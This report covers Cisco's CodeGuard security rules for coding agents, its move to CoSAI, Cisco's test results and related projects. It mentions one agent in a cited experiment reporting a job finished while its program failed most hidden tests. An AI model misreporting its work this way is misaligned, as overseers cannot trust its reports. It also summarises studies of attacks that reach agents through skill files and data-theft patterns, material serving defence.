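Skills keep irrelevant text out of the agent's context. In one tool, OpenCode, developers can instead have the agent fetch all 23 rules from CoSAI's repository at the start of every session. This keeps the rules up to date, but the agent has to read the rules on mobile apps even when it is working on a database.

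### An agent connects a shop to a payment service

Suppose a developer asks an agent to connect an online shop, written in Python, to the payment company Stripe. Stripe gives the shop a secret key, and the quickest way to use it is to paste it into the code, where anyone who ever sees the code can copy it. With CodeGuard installed, the work should go roughly like this:

1. **Design.** The agent looks up which rules apply. The index in Tessl's *CodeGuard Skill*, a copy of the skill in CoSAI's repository, lists ten rules for Python in addition to the three that always apply. The agent's plan should include a place outside the code for the key.
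2. **Writing the key.** Cisco's *No Hardcoded Credentials* forbids keys in code and lists common formats so that the agent can recognise them. Stripe's secret keys, for instance, start with `sk_live_` or `sk_test_`. The agent therefore writes `os.environ["API_KEY"]`, which fetches the key from the settings of the computer that runs the shop.
3. **Checking the certificate.** A digital certificate helps the shop confirm that it is talking to Stripe and not to an impostor. If the developer supplies a certificate file, the agent must flag it for four checks: whether it has expired, whether its key is too short, whether its signature uses an outdated method, and whether its owner simply signed it themselves.
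4. **Review.** The agent, or a second one, goes through the finished code with the same rules, searches for anything that looks like a key, and explains which rules it applied.

When it released the project, Cisco recommended using the rules at all these stages. A mistake missed while the agent is writing may still be found in the review.

Project CodeGuard's *Certificate Best Practices* covers defects in the certificate itself but not the familiar shortcut of turning off certificate checking when a connection fails. With checking off, an impostor could collect the shop's key. The agent would have to find advice about this in the separate cryptography rules, which cover the settings for encrypted connections.

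### Cisco's test of the rules

A Cisco employee who posts as thomas-bartlett reported the test in *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* Cisco's team built two simple agents on the same OpenAI model, GPT-5. One could look up 22 CodeGuard rules and was instructed to check for relevant coding guidelines before it started. The other had no access to the rules. Both agents answered the same 2,717 requests for code, and the team checked their code with scanners, which search for dangerous patterns without running the code.

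| Set of requests | Number | Warnings without rules | Warnings with rules | Change | Programs with no warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own templates | 680 | 107 | 65 | −39% | 88.8% → 92.2% |
| SecurityEval (University of Notre Dame) | 121 | 66 | 27 | −59% | 68.6% → 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval (Meta) | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | −29% | 91.2% → 93.1% |
| Total | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | −36% | about 90% → 93% |

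The reduction was statistically significant in all three sets, so the rules very probably lowered the number of warnings. CyberSecEval is the best guide to the size of the effect, because it is the largest set and Cisco did not write it. It also showed the smallest improvement. Most programs had no warnings even without the rules, so a 36% cut in warnings meant that only about 80 more programs out of 2,717 had no warnings.

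The test has several weaknesses:

- **Scanners make mistakes.** They miss some flaws and raise false alarms, and no security expert checked the programs by hand, as thomas-bartlett acknowledged.
- **Cisco did not report whether the programs worked.** In one example, the agent without the rules unpacked data from a web request with pickle, a Python tool that can run an attacker's code. The agent with the rules switched to the safer JSON format. That is good advice, but if the data arrived in pickle's format, the new program couldn't read it, and a scanner wouldn't notice.
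- **There was no simpler reminder to compare with.** A single sentence asking for secure code might have achieved much of the same effect.
- **The setting was artificial.** Most requests were for short pieces of code in a single file, and the agents were simpler than commercial ones. GPT-5 was the only model, and others may gain more or less from the rules.

### Independent tests of written instructions

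Independent experiments have tested other security instructions, with mixed results. The most relevant is *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which gave four coding agents a 278-word rules file. With the file, one agent reported that it had finished the job, but its program failed most of the researcher's hidden tests. The other three agents' results changed by less than 2.5 points.

The same experiment was also meant to test whether written rules keep agents within security limits, but the results are inconclusive. The agents rarely tried to cross the limits. An error in the researcher's script also left a technical barrier in place at three of the limits whenever agents had the rules file or no file. No agent crossed a fourth limit, on software packages, in 30 runs with the rules file or without any file, so the rules made no observed difference there.

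*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tested defences against attacks that reach agents through skills and similar files. For Codex running GPT-5.4, a safety skill and a rules file cut successful attacks from 25 to 18 out of 60, but completed tasks also fell from 20 to 15. A different set of guardrails did not help Claude Code running GLM-5.1, where successful attacks rose from 19 to 20 and completed tasks fell from 20 to 17. These experiments measured attacks on the agent, not flaws in the code it wrote, so they are only indirect evidence about CodeGuard.

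Security instructions may also make agents worse at writing working code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested both a general security reminder and hints about particular weaknesses. It kept these prompts simple and did not optimise them for security, which it warned "might further decrease agents' functional performance". CodeGuard's much more detailed rules could have a similar effect. A better test would give agents the same tasks with no security instructions, with a one-sentence reminder and with the full CodeGuard rules, then count both the security flaws and the programs that work.

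CodeGuard addresses a gap in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 such files, only 14.8% of which included anything about security. Most developers who write these files could therefore add CodeGuard's rules without duplicating their own.

### Why the rules can't replace other safeguards

An agent may overlook or misunderstand a written rule, but a scanner that blocks any code containing a Stripe key works even if the agent has ignored the instructions. Cisco said at the launch that the rules "do not guarantee that any given output is secure" and should not replace review by other engineers.

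The rules can also fail to reach the agent. Early releases of CodeGuard put the skill for Codex in a folder that Codex does not search, so Codex ignored it without any warning. Developers who had followed the instructions could easily have believed the rules were working. The project has since fixed the location, and its guide suggests asking the agent to write something like a password function to see whether it follows the rules.

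### What the donation changed

The donation changed who runs the project much more than its licensing. Before the move, the rules were already under CC BY 4.0 and the code under Apache 2.0, according to SourcePulse's *rules by project-codeguard*. CoSAI's charter requires the same licences, which already let companies copy and adapt CodeGuard for free.

Cisco no longer decides alone what goes into the rules, because the special interest group is open to people from other organisations. Anyone who contributes on behalf of an employer needs a company licence agreement as well as a personal one. Cisco promised that its engineers would keep working on CodeGuard, and predicted contributions from members such as Google, Anthropic and Microsoft.

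The early records show Cisco doing most of the work. Project CodeGuard's *Releases* lists six changes in version 1.3.1, the release after the move, none of which changed a rule. Santos and thomas-bartlett made two each, and a contributor called ramraaj25 made the other two. One early release is weak evidence about later work, though, and the project has since added support for more coding tools, including OpenClaw and Hermes.

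CodeGuard's guide now uses the roles from CoSAI's Risk Map to show who is responsible for each way of installing the rules. For example, an application developer usually installs them for one project, while a company's AI governance team handles company-wide adoption.

CodeGuard has attracted more interest on GitHub than the workstreams' papers, but the numbers are small. Project CodeGuard's *Software Security Skill* (2026), a listing in a public directory of skills, shows 239 stars and 238 installations. In July 2026, the most-starred of the four workstream repositories had 120. The installation count covers only that directory, not downloads of the rules from GitHub. Cisco has said it uses CodeGuard internally "with great success", but gave no figures.

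### What Cisco gains

Cisco sells AI Defense, which helps companies find the AI systems they use, scan their components and test them with simulated attacks. *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026) announced in November 2026 that Cisco would use one of Anthropic's most capable models for those attacks. CodeGuard doesn't compete with AI Defense, because it improves the code that agents write and does not monitor a company's AI systems.

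Cisco probably gains in two main ways. Engineers at other companies may improve rules that Cisco's developers use every day, which would save Cisco work. CodeGuard also brings Cisco's name to developers and security teams, some of whom choose products like AI Defense. Neither benefit makes the rules less useful to others. The rules are public, so anyone can check them for advertising, and those on keys and certificates don't recommend any Cisco product.

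### The projects Cisco took elsewhere

Cisco develops open-source AI software in several places, and CoSAI is not the one it uses most. AGNTCY, which helps AI agents from different companies find, identify and message one another, moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. APMdigest's *Linux Foundation Welcomes the AGNTCY Project* listed Cisco, Dell, Google Cloud, Oracle and Red Hat as the project's first members there. Cisco also develops scanners that check agents' tools and skills for security problems.

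In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry, a language for writing rules that detect attacks on AI agents. According to *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026), it looks for attacks whose individual steps seem harmless. For instance, an agent might have good reason to read a customer file or send an email, but sending an email right after reading the file could be data theft. Quarry closely fits CoSAI's subject, but Cisco seems to have released it without the coalition. Cisco could still donate Quarry to the coalition, as it did with CodeGuard after running that project alone for almost four months.

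#### Shirudo

Cisco and OpenAI launched Shirudo on 23 November 2026 to protect Linux computers from known flaws until their operators can install a proper fix. An AI agent writes a small program, called a shield, that blocks a particular attack. The agent can first try the shield in a mode that only observes, then load it into the core of the operating system without a restart. OpenAI reported that in a controlled test, a shield written by Codex stopped an attack on Elasticsearch, a widely used search program. That shows the method can work, but one attempt is little evidence of how often it would.

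The two companies appear to run Shirudo themselves. It has its own GitHub organisation, and they have invited outside developers to contribute. Shirudo grew out of Tetragon, an older security tool that belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (Isovalent, 2023), but the companies do not seem to have given Shirudo to that foundation or to CoSAI.

Cisco and OpenAI are both founding sponsors of CoSAI, so they could easily have proposed Shirudo there. A good reason not to is that CoSAI's charter covers risks specific to AI systems, while Shirudo protects ordinary software such as Elasticsearch. *Cisco and OpenAI launch Shirudo open-source infrastructure shield to prevent AI-driven cyberattacks* (Wheatley, 2026) describes it as the first project in a wider effort by the two companies to make computing infrastructure more secure.

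#### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Cisco is also a founding partner of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026 and leads. The alliance wants defenders to have powerful AI tools that they can inspect and control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026). The Linux Foundation published the alliance's first proposal. There is no sign of a formal link to CoSAI, although Nvidia, Cisco and IBM belong to both.

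Cisco, Nvidia, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of that proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Under SAFE, companies would confidentially report security incidents, misbehaviour by AI agents and near misses. The alliance would warn anyone affected and look for safeguards that keep failing.

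SAFE, an exchange that was still only a proposal in August 2026, overlaps somewhat with CoSAI's incident response framework. The framework helps an organisation handle an incident, while SAFE would let many others learn from it. Reports collected through SAFE could also show whether CoSAI's advice works in real attacks.

The alliance had more than 120 members by then, far more than CoSAI, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined. All three are founding sponsors of CoSAI, so Cisco still has good reason to use CoSAI for work such as CodeGuard, which depends on the companies that make coding agents.
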